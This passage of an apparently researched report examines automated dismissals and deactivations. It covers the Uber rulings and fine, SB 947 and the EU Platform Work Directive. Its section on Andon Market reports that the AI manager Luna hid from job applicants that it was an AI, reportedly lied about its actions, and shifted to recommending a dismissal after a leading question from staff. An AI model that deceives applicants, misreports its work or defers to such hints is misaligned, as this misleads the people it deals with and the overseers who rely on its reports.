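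In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another used it. The ruling could plausibly extend to a platform that does both, but that is an inference. Even if it does, a court would still need to examine the human review, because an employee who regularly investigates and rejects high scores isn't drawing strongly on them as the bank was.

In February 2025, the court considered how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

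For example, a driver could be told that the software suspended her because six of her last 40 trips were more than 30 per cent longer than the suggested route, and that four such trips would not have triggered a suspension. She could then check the six trips against her own messages, receipts or dashcam footage, which she could not do if the notice said only "We detected irregular activity".

The court required a company claiming trade secrets to give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. This goes further than the Amsterdam rulings by setting out a procedure. The practical standards are still developing. The Dutch data protection authority consulted on meaningful human intervention in March 2025 and on explanations and trade secrets in April 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated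 driver blocking*.

### The Dutch fine of 2026

In August 2026, the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The 2023 Amsterdam case had concerned whether two employees did enough. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority this time found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

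Uber has appealed. It told the Associated Press that it had discontinued the policies years ago and that drivers now get human reviews and a right to appeal (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). The authority agrees that the violations have stopped, but the two disagree about the earlier suspensions. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it has never automated permanent deactivation of any kind (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report carried in Formosa Deportiva).

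Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out drivers the software temporarily suspended for suspected fraud. But it makes part of the dispute easy to investigate, because if employees made those 126 decisions, Uber should be able to produce a record of an employee making each one.

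The drivers' campaign has since moved on to pay. In a collective claim, WIE International alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' fares and allocating their rides. No court has yet upheld these allegations.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang's face checks

Uber also uses software to check that the person working is the account holder. Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019 and repeatedly had trouble with its face-verification checks. Uber Eats removed him from the platform in 2021, telling him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photographs, according to his solicitors, Bates Wells. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that Microsoft supplied the software and had acknowledged that it was less accurate for people from ethnic minorities.

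In October 2021, Manjang brought claims of indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation before an employment tribunal. Britain's equality regulator and the drivers' union paid for the case. Uber Eats tried to have the claims struck out, but the judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023 (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). The parties settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, while the case was still in its preliminary stages. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that Uber had reinstated Manjang and that he was still delivering for it at the time.

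Uber said its checks included "robust human review". The case settled, so the tribunal never ruled on this claim or on whether the software discriminated. As with Amazon Flex's identity checks, a reviewer would have needed to look at the actual photographs. If a reviewer compared them with Manjang's account picture and concluded that they showed different people, an investigator would want to see the photographs and what the software had shown the reviewer, and to know whether the reviewer saw the software's result before comparing them.

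### How often platforms reverse deactivations

Court cases can't show how common mistakes are. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) offers some figures from the United States, where Article 22 does not apply. The organisation surveyed platform workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023, working with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association. The association hired a local worker in each of three cities to recruit others online and in places like restaurants and airports. Of 1,028 people who opened the questionnaire, 476 answered at least one question. Researchers removed ineligible, unreliable and duplicate entries and outliers, leaving 127 responses.

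Forty of the 127 workers had been deactivated at least once. Nearly half of these said the platform eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. A third of the deactivated workers had received no explanation, and over a third could not work out how to appeal.

Human Rights Watch considers the reversals a sign of a high error rate. The reversals suggest that errors were common among these workers, but "nearly half" of 40 is fewer than 20 people, and the organisation warns that the sample is not representative. Workers with a grievance may be more willing to spend 20 minutes on a questionnaire about working conditions, but recruiting people waiting at airports misses many who lost their accounts for good. Counting reversals also leaves out innocent workers who never managed to appeal.

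Two of the workers Human Rights Watch interviewed had their own evidence. One was Lucy M., whom Favor, a Texas delivery company, deactivated in November 2020 for supposedly failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data showing that she had completed it, and Favor reinstated her a week later. By then, she had lost a week's income and fallen behind on her rent.

In the same month, Shipt, a grocery delivery service, told Sandra C. that more than 10 per cent of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month, which is under 2 per cent, though Shipt may have used a different period. She took the course because she decided it would be easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, although she had, and she had to take it twice more to get her account back.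 Someone who read only Shipt's records might take her attendance as an admission that the figure was right.

### The case for suspending first

Platforms have a reasonable argument for letting software act before a person reviews the case. If a stranger is driving on someone else's account, a passenger may get into the car before an employee can check. Fraud can also continue while a case awaits review. Uber's examples include taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Advance warning could also let a dishonest driver withdraw the money or destroy evidence.

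Even accurate software can suspend many honest drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a platform's 10,000 drivers are committing fraud. The software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 honest drivers, which is 99 people. More than half of the 189 drivers it suspends are then innocent, so a reviewer who assumes that a flag probably means guilt would be wrong more often than right.

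Whether an immediate suspension is acceptable depends on what it prevents. It is easy to justify if passengers would otherwise be at serious risk, even if most of the alarms are false. It is harder to justify for a padded fare, because the platform could withhold the disputed amount and leave the account open. There is almost no case for acting that fast on low ratings, because they accumulate over many trips and someone usually has time to read the complaints and talk to the driver.

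The argument also covers only the period before a person can reasonably investigate. Uber says its fraud suspensions were usually brief, but that gives little indication of how long the longest ones lasted, and Lucy M.'s week-long suspension was enough to put her behind on rent. The EU's Platform Work Directive sets stricter rules, but under the GDPR alone, a platform might argue that an automatic block is necessary for its contract with the driver. It would then have to offer human intervention and keep records showing how long each driver waited for it.

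Human Rights Watch recommends that platforms compensate workers for lost wages when a deactivation proves mistaken or poorly substantiated. A platform could still block an account at once when it suspects danger, but the compensation would give it a financial reason to review suspensions quickly and set the software's threshold more carefully.

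## A language model as store manager at Andon Market

In the summer of 2026, staff of Andon Labs asked Luna, the AI manager of the company's San Francisco gift shop, Andon Market, to consider a worker's repeated lateness. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff carried it out. People had raised the problem first, whereas at Uber software flagged drivers and employees approved the deactivations. On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee "for the first time (that we know of)".

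### The shop and its manager

Andon Labs is a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease on the shop at $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs gave Luna, the store's AI manager, a starting budget of $100,000, internet access and a company credit card, and instructed it to set up a profitable shop. The shop opened on 1 April.

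Luna is a language model, software that generates text from the text it receives. A connected program turns some of Luna's output into actions, such as sending an email. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had security cameras, email and a phone line, and that it picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

Andon Labs has run Luna on more than one model. The company says Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, when it recommended the dismissal, although The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. During a later incident in July, Luna was using Claude Fable 5. A file containing only "Luna decided" therefore doesn't identify the model that produced the decision.

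Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It offered some applicants work after a single call. When one applicant mentioned the lack of video, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. It had left out of the advertisements that it was an AI because this would "likely deter good applicants". It also set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired, according to SUCCESS. With so few people, the gap could have an innocent explanation, but checking would require knowing the reasons behind each offer.

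Luna had hired three people before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay, so Luna could recommend a dismissal but had no employment contract with them to end.

### From the handbook to the dismissal

Luna wrote the attendance policy after Andon Labs asked whether the shop had any basic workplace rules. Under the policy, three unexcused late arrivals within a rolling 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could then lead to reduced hours or termination, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*.

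Luna then lost track of the handbook. A language model can process only the text in its context window, which is limited in size. An agent that works for months has to store older material elsewhere and retrieve it when needed. When the worker arrived late, Luna didn't search for a rule about lateness. Luna found the handbook when someone told it to look, so the handbook was still in storage.

The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and one Sunday, while working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of The Decoder's report. Once, when the worker said they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" and asked them not to rush. The worker clocked in at 11:08.

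Besides lateness, TechFeed lists complaints that the worker bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. When the worker messaged Luna that they were heading out, it told them to come back. It later noted that the front-door camera showed the shop open and empty at 16:10.

An Andon Labs employee eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. According to TechFeed, the employee also asked it to look for grounds for dismissal, which would mean the first prompt had already suggested the outcome. Luna instead proposed a documented verbal warning because it found no earlier formal step on file. It said it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting."

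The employee replied that formal conversations with the worker had already happened offline. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which relays Time magazine's account of the logs, quotes the employee's next request: "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit."

Luna then reviewed the worker's history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the card purchases, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It suggested a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative, and advised that a person deliver the news in a conversation. Andon Labs' staff reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker, apparently in July.

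### What the attendance policy allowed

The worker arrived late 17 times in 23 shifts, but the handbook counted only unexcused lateness. Lateness up to 10:45 is hard to count as unexcused when a manager has told the worker that arriving then is no problem, but that permission did not cover the remaining 23 minutes. An investigator would have to check all 17 arrivals this way, using the messages as well as the clock. The 11 that Luna did not record are harder to judge, because it may have either permitted or overlooked them.

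The policy also called for a written warning before termination, and accounts differ on whether the worker received one. Mint reports that Luna issued no warning. The Next Web says that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. According to TechFeed, the Andon Labs employee told Luna that the earlier conversations had included a written warning.

These accounts may be compatible if Andon Labs' staff gave the warnings themselves. In that case, Luna's file lacked the warnings on which the dismissal depended, and Luna changed its advice after an employee told it about events it had no record of. A dated letter, with proof that the worker received it, would be far better evidence of the warnings than another conversation with Luna.

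### Who made the decision

Andon Labs announced that Luna "decided to part ways with an employee". In a longer account, the company acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. Lukas Petersson, its co-founder and chief executive, sees the case mainly as evidence of the AI's passivity. He told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the experiment had not shown the AI to be more ruthless. He also said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical.

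There is good evidence that Luna managed staff passively. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, approved all 26 requests for time off and issued no warnings for 27 unauthorised late arrivals. After the dismissal, another worker at the San Francisco shop told Luna they would be half an hour late but opened 91 minutes late, which Luna logged as "no issue".

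LobsterBlog's less flattering explanation is that the model complied once a manager had made clear that they wanted the worker fired. Petersson told Time that the request to think about the worker's fit was "a leading question" that signalled what he wanted. Luna's earlier offer to go further if the employee saw cause also suggests that it was ready to defer.

However, the employee had supplied a new fact along with the hint. A careful human manager might also move from a warning to dismissal after learning that earlier warnings had failed. The conversation logs don't show how much each influenced the recommendation, but Andon Labs could test this by running the same case with the earlier conversations but no hint, and again with the hint but no earlier conversations. It could then add a run in which the employee hints that the worker deserves another chance. If the recommendation followed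 the hint each time, LobsterBlog's explanation would be much stronger.

In its post of 14 August, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*, Andon Labs reported a different test, in which it replayed the dismissal scenario three times on each of seven models. According to TechFeed, four models recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. If the other two models each recommended it once or twice, 14 to 16 of the 21 runs ended in a recommendation to dismiss.

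This supports the company's statement that most models would have done the same, at least for the models it tested. But three runs give little evidence of how often any one model recommends dismissal. A model that recommends it 80 per cent of the time has about an even chance of doing so in all three runs, and one that recommends it 20 per cent of the time has about the same chance of never doing so in three runs.

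Agreement among models also doesn't show that they judged the case independently of the person asking. If every replay included the leading question, the models may all have responded to the same hint. A result from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model notorious for agreeing with its users, complicates this explanation. After a user on X predicted that it would not fire the worker, Andon Labs tested it and found that it chose dismissal in only 20 per cent of runs. If it had followed the Andon Labs employee's hint, it should have recommended dismissal more often. It may instead have been lenient towards everyone, including the worker described in the prompt.

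The hiring tests show more clearly how much a human prompt could change the models' decisions. Luna recommended a replacement worker despite several concerns about the applicant, as did the models in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed employee's behaviour, the models in 18 of 21 runs switched to checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's referees but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift. It then again recommended hiring the applicant, as did the models in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get the job.

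On this evidence, Andon Labs made the decision to dismiss. Its staff reopened the question, supplied the fact that changed Luna's recommendation, signalled which answer they favoured and could have rejected the recommendation. Luna provided an assessment and a written case for dismissal. The Amsterdam judges had examined what Uber's employees added to the software's result. Luna's own contribution is less clear, since the staff had nearly reached the conclusion already.

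Employers may also have reasons of their own to describe a decision as human or automated. Amazon's lawyer benefited from saying that supervisors had no input, and Uber benefited from saying that its employees decided. A first firing by an AI is valuable publicity for Andon Labs, although the company does not sell automated dismissals. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, says the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up. To its credit, the company published the exchanges that weaken its headline.

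### What the workers said

A part-time employee who had worked at the shop from the start told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He called his dismissed colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna was failing to make the shop profitable. Its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months.

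Felix Carson, who also worked there, told Time that the work was disgusting but that he needed the job, according to Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian report based on the magazine's article. Carson agreed that a human manager would probably have dismissed the worker sooner, but he hoped AI managers would not become common.

The dismissed worker has not given a public account. Time agreed with Andon Labs not to name the worker, who did not reply to its request for comment. Everything known about the snacks, the instructions and the earlier conversations so far comes from the employer, its agent or colleagues. The worker might accept all of it, or might say that nobody ever warned them.

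### The agent's records and the company's

Luna's descriptions of its own work are not reliable enough to fill that gap. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, says that Luna lied about its actions at the store. The entry is AI-generated, but Moneywise also reports that Luna lied and "routinely overpromised". "Lied" implies an intention that is hard to establish in a language model, which can also make a false statement because the relevant record is missing from its context. A false statement misleads an investigator whether or not the model intended to deceive.

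Readers asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, responds with examples of orders and schedule changes that it says no human approved beforehand. The examples may be accurate, but they are the agent's own account of its independence. A reader would need the messages and approvals from those days to check them.

Such records existed for much of the dismissal. The table lists them and who held each one, though the holders are partly inferred from Andon Labs' control of the shop and its systems.

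| Record | Who or what produced it | Who held it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee handbook | Luna | Andon Labs, in Luna's stored memory | The attendance rule |
| Attendance notes | Luna | Andon Labs | Six of the 17 late arrivals |
| Clock-in times | The worker, using the time clock | Andon Labs | When the worker clocked in |
| Front-door footage | The camera | Andon Labs | Whether the shop was open and staffed |
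| Messages about lateness | The worker and Luna | Andon Labs and probably the worker | Which late arrivals Luna excused |
| Conversation about dismissal | An Andon Labs employee and Luna | Andon Labs | Who proposed what, and in which order |
| Any written warning | Probably Andon Labs' staff | Andon Labs and, if it was delivered, the worker | Whether the employer followed its policy |

Luna wrote the rule, kept the attendance notes, applied the rule and described the result, so one failure could affect all four. Without the handbook in its context, Luna had less reason to record each late arrival as a possible breach. The incomplete notes then made the pattern harder to notice. The figure of 17 must have come from a source other than Luna's six entries, most likely the clock-in times. Those times need checking too, because Luna had complained that the worker did not clock in and out accurately.

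A separate Andon Labs system continuously checked Luna's behaviour against its standing instructions and alerted staff to violations. But an agent can forget a rule in its own handbook without violating those instructions, and the worker's lateness continued for months.

The clock, the camera and the monitoring system were separate from Luna, but the employer owned them all. Only the messages and any warning letter were likely to have copies outside the employer's control. The worker would also need a dated copy of the handbook, because Luna could change it. SUCCESS reports that Luna updated the handbook after seeing security footage of an employee checking their phone. If Luna had later cited that employee for breaking the new rule, only the dates could show whether the rule was already in force when they checked their phone.

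## Laws in California and the European Union that require a human decision

Andon Labs chose to have its staff review Luna's recommendation, but California will soon require such reviews in many cases. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it will forbid employers to discipline or dismiss an employee based solely on the output of an automated decision system. The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

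California's law covers employees, which excludes gig workers who are genuinely self-employed. The directive covers those workers along with other gig workers, but not the staff of an ordinary warehouse.

A hypothetical dismissal shows how each law works. The packer's score fell to 92.5 per cent because the software counted a 45-minute conveyor stoppage as working time. In this example, the conveyor now stops on every shift, and after four weeks of scores below 95 per cent, the software recommends dismissing her. A manager sees the four scores and the recommendation, and clicks to approve the dismissal without looking at the maintenance team's tickets, which record every stoppage.

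### The packer in California

Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), software is an automated decision system only if it derives from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI. The packer's score and the recommendation both fit this definition. The definition excludes calculators and databases, so an employer whose software only counts warnings, as Amazon's did in Baltimore, might argue that the software is a calculator. That argument looks weak if the count produces a termination notice, but no court has considered it yet.

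An employer may not rely "solely" on the system's output. An employer that relies "primarily" on it must have a person corroborate the decision before acting on it. One that relies on it less need not corroborate it or notify the worker. The statute defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". The packer's dismissal is unlawful from the start unless the manager's click counts as human judgement, but if a click is enough, almost no employer will ever rely solely on software. The Amsterdam appeal judges would probably have called the click symbolic, but their reading of European law doesn't bind a Californian court.

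"Primarily" is harder to apply because it depends on how much weight the manager gave each piece of evidence. Suppose she had also read an old appraisal describing the packer as slow. The employer could claim that the appraisal mattered as much as the score. An investigator could test this by looking at other workers with poor appraisals and good scores. If managers dismissed none of them but nearly everyone with a score below the threshold, the appraisals probably made little difference.

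An employer that admits relying primarily on the software must direct a person to corroborate the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a briefing for employers, interprets this as requiring a review of appraisals, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The statute gives these only as examples of supporting information and lets the reviewer use the data behind the score instead. A reviewer could therefore divide the packer's items by her hours, get 92.5 again and treat the decision as corroborated, despite having only checked the software's arithmetic and repeated its mistake.

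The packer has a better argument under another provision, which bars the employer from using an output if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A reviewer who opened the maintenance tickets would almost certainly reach that conclusion, but the law doesn't require anyone to open them. Senator Jerry McNerney's office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, when he introduced the bill, but only "verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, in August.

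When the employer tells the packer she is dismissed, it must also give her a separate notice in plain language. The notice must identify whom she can contact and state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal. It need not name the reviewer or describe what they examined, so it could be the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the maintenance tickets or only repeated the division.

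The packer can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used. An employer might offer "weekly packing rate, four weeks, each below 95 per cent", which would not help her much. The scan times would be more useful because they would show a long gap in each shift that she could match to a stoppage. Scores for other people at the same bench would also help, even without names, but the law entitles her only to a description of her own data.

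### Proving and punishing a breach

SB 947 helps workers most by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules on review and notice. A Californian employer without records could lose the way Uber did in Amsterdam.

However, the worker first has to know about the software. The packer will suspect it because she carries a scanner. An office worker may not know that her manager privately consulted a productivity score, and an employer that denies relying primarily on it will not send her a notice.

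The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A warehouse that skipped the review in 300 dismissals, roughly Amazon's total in Baltimore, would owe $150,000 at one violation each. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the commissioner's remedies. Employees cannot sue for lost wages or emotional distress under SB 947, according to the National Law Review, but a separate California law lets them sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties. A union contract can replace the law's requirements if it expressly waives the law and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

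SB 947 does not require employers to write up the review, but CDF Labor Law advises them to. In the packer's case, good evidence of a review would be a dated note, written before the dismissal, that names the reviewer, lists the records they opened and explains why her rate was low. A note written after she complained would be much weaker. A message from the reviewer asking the maintenance team about her bench, with the reply, would be better than either note, because a second person took part and nobody wrote it for use in a dispute.

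### The 2025 veto and the narrower bill

SB 947 was McNerney's second attempt. His first bill, SB 7, would have required employers to notify workers when using automated systems in decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline and termination, Law360 reported. It passed both houses in September 2025, and Newsom vetoed it the next month. He shared McNerney's concern about unregulated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* incorrectly describes this as a veto of SB 947.

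The second bill left out hiring and promotion. It required notice only after a decision, so an employer would not have to announce every scheduling program in advance. Legislators then narrowed it again. The table compares earlier versions of SB 947 with the final one. Its sources are the bill history on CalMatters and, for predictions, the summary from McNerney's office.

| Subject | Earlier versions of SB 947 | Enacted law |
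|---|---|---|
| People protected | Workers, including those facing deactivation | Employees |
| When the worker gets a notice | The system assisted in the decision | The employer relied primarily on the system |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months of the worker's data | A description of the data |
| Lawsuits for damages by workers | Allowed | Removed |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |
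| Predictions | No systems that use personal information to predict what workers will do | No predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights |

The packer would have more trouble finding the conveyor fault in a description than in a copy of the data. Since she could not sue, she would have to persuade an official to take up her case, which would be harder without evidence of a fault.

SB 947 leaves out gig workers by protecting only employees. The National Law Review calls this a "specific carveout", but no clause mentions gig workers. Mondaq's summary of an earlier version lists contractors, and LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates the last amendments to 21 August. Those amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation" from the main provisions, but left "deactivation decision" in the clause on the burden of proof. A contractor such as Stephen Normandin would probably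 get no help from that phrase, because he would first have to prove that he was really an employee.

### The packer on a European platform

Suppose the packer lives in the EU and gets her shifts through an app that sends people to warehouses, scores their work and closes the accounts of low scorers. If her country has fully written the Platform Work Directive, officially *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), into national law, the directive's rules would cover her because the app organises paid work for customers and uses automated monitoring. The rules on algorithmic management apply even if she is self-employed, though the right to an explanation and review excludes some people who trade as businesses.

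Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that harms the worker as much. Platforms cannot rely on contractual necessity or the worker's consent to automate these decisions, although the GDPR sometimes allows this. The rule also covers short suspensions, so a ride-hailing company that suspects a stranger is using a driver's account would need an employee on duty to block it, even at night.

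The directive does not specify how much thought a human decision requires, so whether the manager's click counts as one could be disputed in Europe as well. But the platform must also employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override those systems. It would have difficulty showing compliance if a manager saw only four scores, or if her own boss expected her to approve every recommendation.

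The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise oversight staff for doing this job. This protection could ease the pressure to rush reviews that former Amazon Flex employees described. Suppose a reviewer overrides a third of the software's recommendations and the platform then moves her to night shifts, citing slow work. To challenge the move, she would want her colleagues' speed and override rates. She would have a good case if equally slow reviewers who approved every recommendation kept their day shifts.

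Her protection has two weaknesses. It applies to people whom the platform has charged with oversight and evaluation, and a platform might argue that an employee who only closes accounts is not one of them. The directive also has no provision that shifts the burden of proof to the platform for oversight staff, as it does in some cases where platform workers claim they lost work for using their rights.

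At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives. This could uncover a problem that the packer's reviewer missed. For example, low scores for everyone who used the same bench would suggest a fault, which a reviewer looking at one low score could mistake for slow work. If the evaluation shows that decisions infringed workers' rights, the platform must act to prevent further infringements, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

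### Written reasons and the worker's own copy

The packer must receive written reasons by the day her account closes. She can discuss the facts, including the conveyor, with a contact person who has the training and authority to do so. She can also request a review, and the platform then has two weeks to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The emails Amazon sent Normandin would not have met that standard.

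If the decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. This deadline can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. If the worker spends ten days collecting evidence before requesting a review, the reply is due two weeks later, on day 24, but the decision had to be corrected by day 14. If national laws don't resolve this conflict, courts will have to.

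A worker who receives written reasons has a dated document that the platform cannot later change without her noticing. The document doesn't prove that a person made the decision, because a language model can write a precise paragraph about a score of 92.5 and the platform can send it automatically.

To prove that a person decided to close an account, the platform needs, as Uber did in Amsterdam, a record made during the review. It also needs a record of when the account closed. If the software closed it at 3 a.m. and an employee approved the closure at 9 a.m., the software made the decision. The review after a complaint needs its own evidence. A reply to the packer is more convincing if it discusses the stoppages she reported and explains what the reviewer learned about them from the warehouse than if it repeats her score.

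The packer can also build up a record before any dispute. The European Union directive gives platform workers the right to transfer their work data, including ratings and reviews, using free tools from the platform. The platform must send the data directly to someone else if she asks, so she could have her shift data sent to her union every Friday. The union's copy could be better evidence than anything SB 947 guarantees, provided workers start these transfers before a dispute arises.

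Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Fines of that size give platforms a stronger reason to keep good records than a penalty of $500 per violation.

### Four states by the deadline

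Few platform workers can use these rights yet. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian report of a count by the news site EUobserver. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) had listed the same countries except Lithuania. Both counts could be correct if Lithuania implemented the directive between them.

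Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law by late November. In a country with no national law implementing the directive, a worker generally cannot sue a private platform under it and must rely on the GDPR or existing labour law.

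The European Commission can take governments to court for adopting a directive late. In 2025, the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers. On the day of the deadline for the directive on gig workers, the Commission asked governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*.

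The laws governments eventually adopt may matter more than the missed deadline. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute found the delays neither surprising nor dramatic, particularly in countries with recent or coming elections. She was more worried that the Czech government would use the new law to weaken labour protection in other sectors.

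### Ordinary employees in the EU and Britain

The directive would not help the packer if she worked directly for a European warehouse. The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could fill part of this gap. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push* reported in July 2026 that the Commission was consulting employers and unions on transparency in automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring. Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) also lists human control among the act's aims.

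The Commission had not published the proposal by the end of November. Its executive vice-president for jobs, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to see it adopted in early December, according to Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. After adoption it would still be a proposal, which the European Parliament and member states would have to negotiate. The article argues that it should guarantee independent human review and hold employers responsible for software they buy from vendors. Both measures would help the packer, but the Commission's text may not include them. Until that text is published, nobody can work out what record an employer would need.

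Britain, by contrast, has loosened its limits on fully automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which keep tight limits like the old ones mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or trade union membership. For other data, an employer with a lawful basis for using the data can usually automate the decision. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

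A British warehouse could therefore let software dismiss the packer without breaking this rule, since packing rates are not normally sensitive data. She might still win a claim for unfair dismissal. The human review would happen after the dismissal and only at her request, so the evidence of that review would be her request, the employer's answer and any sign that the reviewer investigated the conveyor.

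If the employer claims that its manager took part from the start, it has to show "meaningful human involvement", the new test for whether a decision is solely automated. The Act requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The manager's click after four automated scores would be weak evidence of meaningful involvement, much as it was under the older European rule.

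### The Oxford proposal and employers' objections

*Regulating AI at Work*, a University of Oxford policy blueprint by Adams-Prassl, proposes stricter rules than those in Britain, California or current EU law on ordinary employment. It would ban all automated terminations and require a person to be meaningfully involved in every termination. It would still let software suspend someone immediately in an emergency, which the Platform Work Directive does not allow. The blueprint cites a rule against relying solely on electronic monitoring as an example of Californian employment law, but the rule comes from AB 1651, an earlier bill that never became law, and SB 947 is now a better example.

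A separate proposal in the blueprint would give workers a right to accurate decisions. They could get a written explanation, add facts the employer missed, discuss them with someone who has authority, and have the decision corrected if it was based on incorrect facts.

California employers opposed SB 947 chiefly because of its breadth and cost. The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill regulated low-risk uses and created compliance burdens and legal risk. The California Hospital Association also opposed it through a coalition, according to the association's *Bill Tracker*. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that advises employers, warned that the bill's definition could cover systems that rank job applicants or flag employees for discipline.

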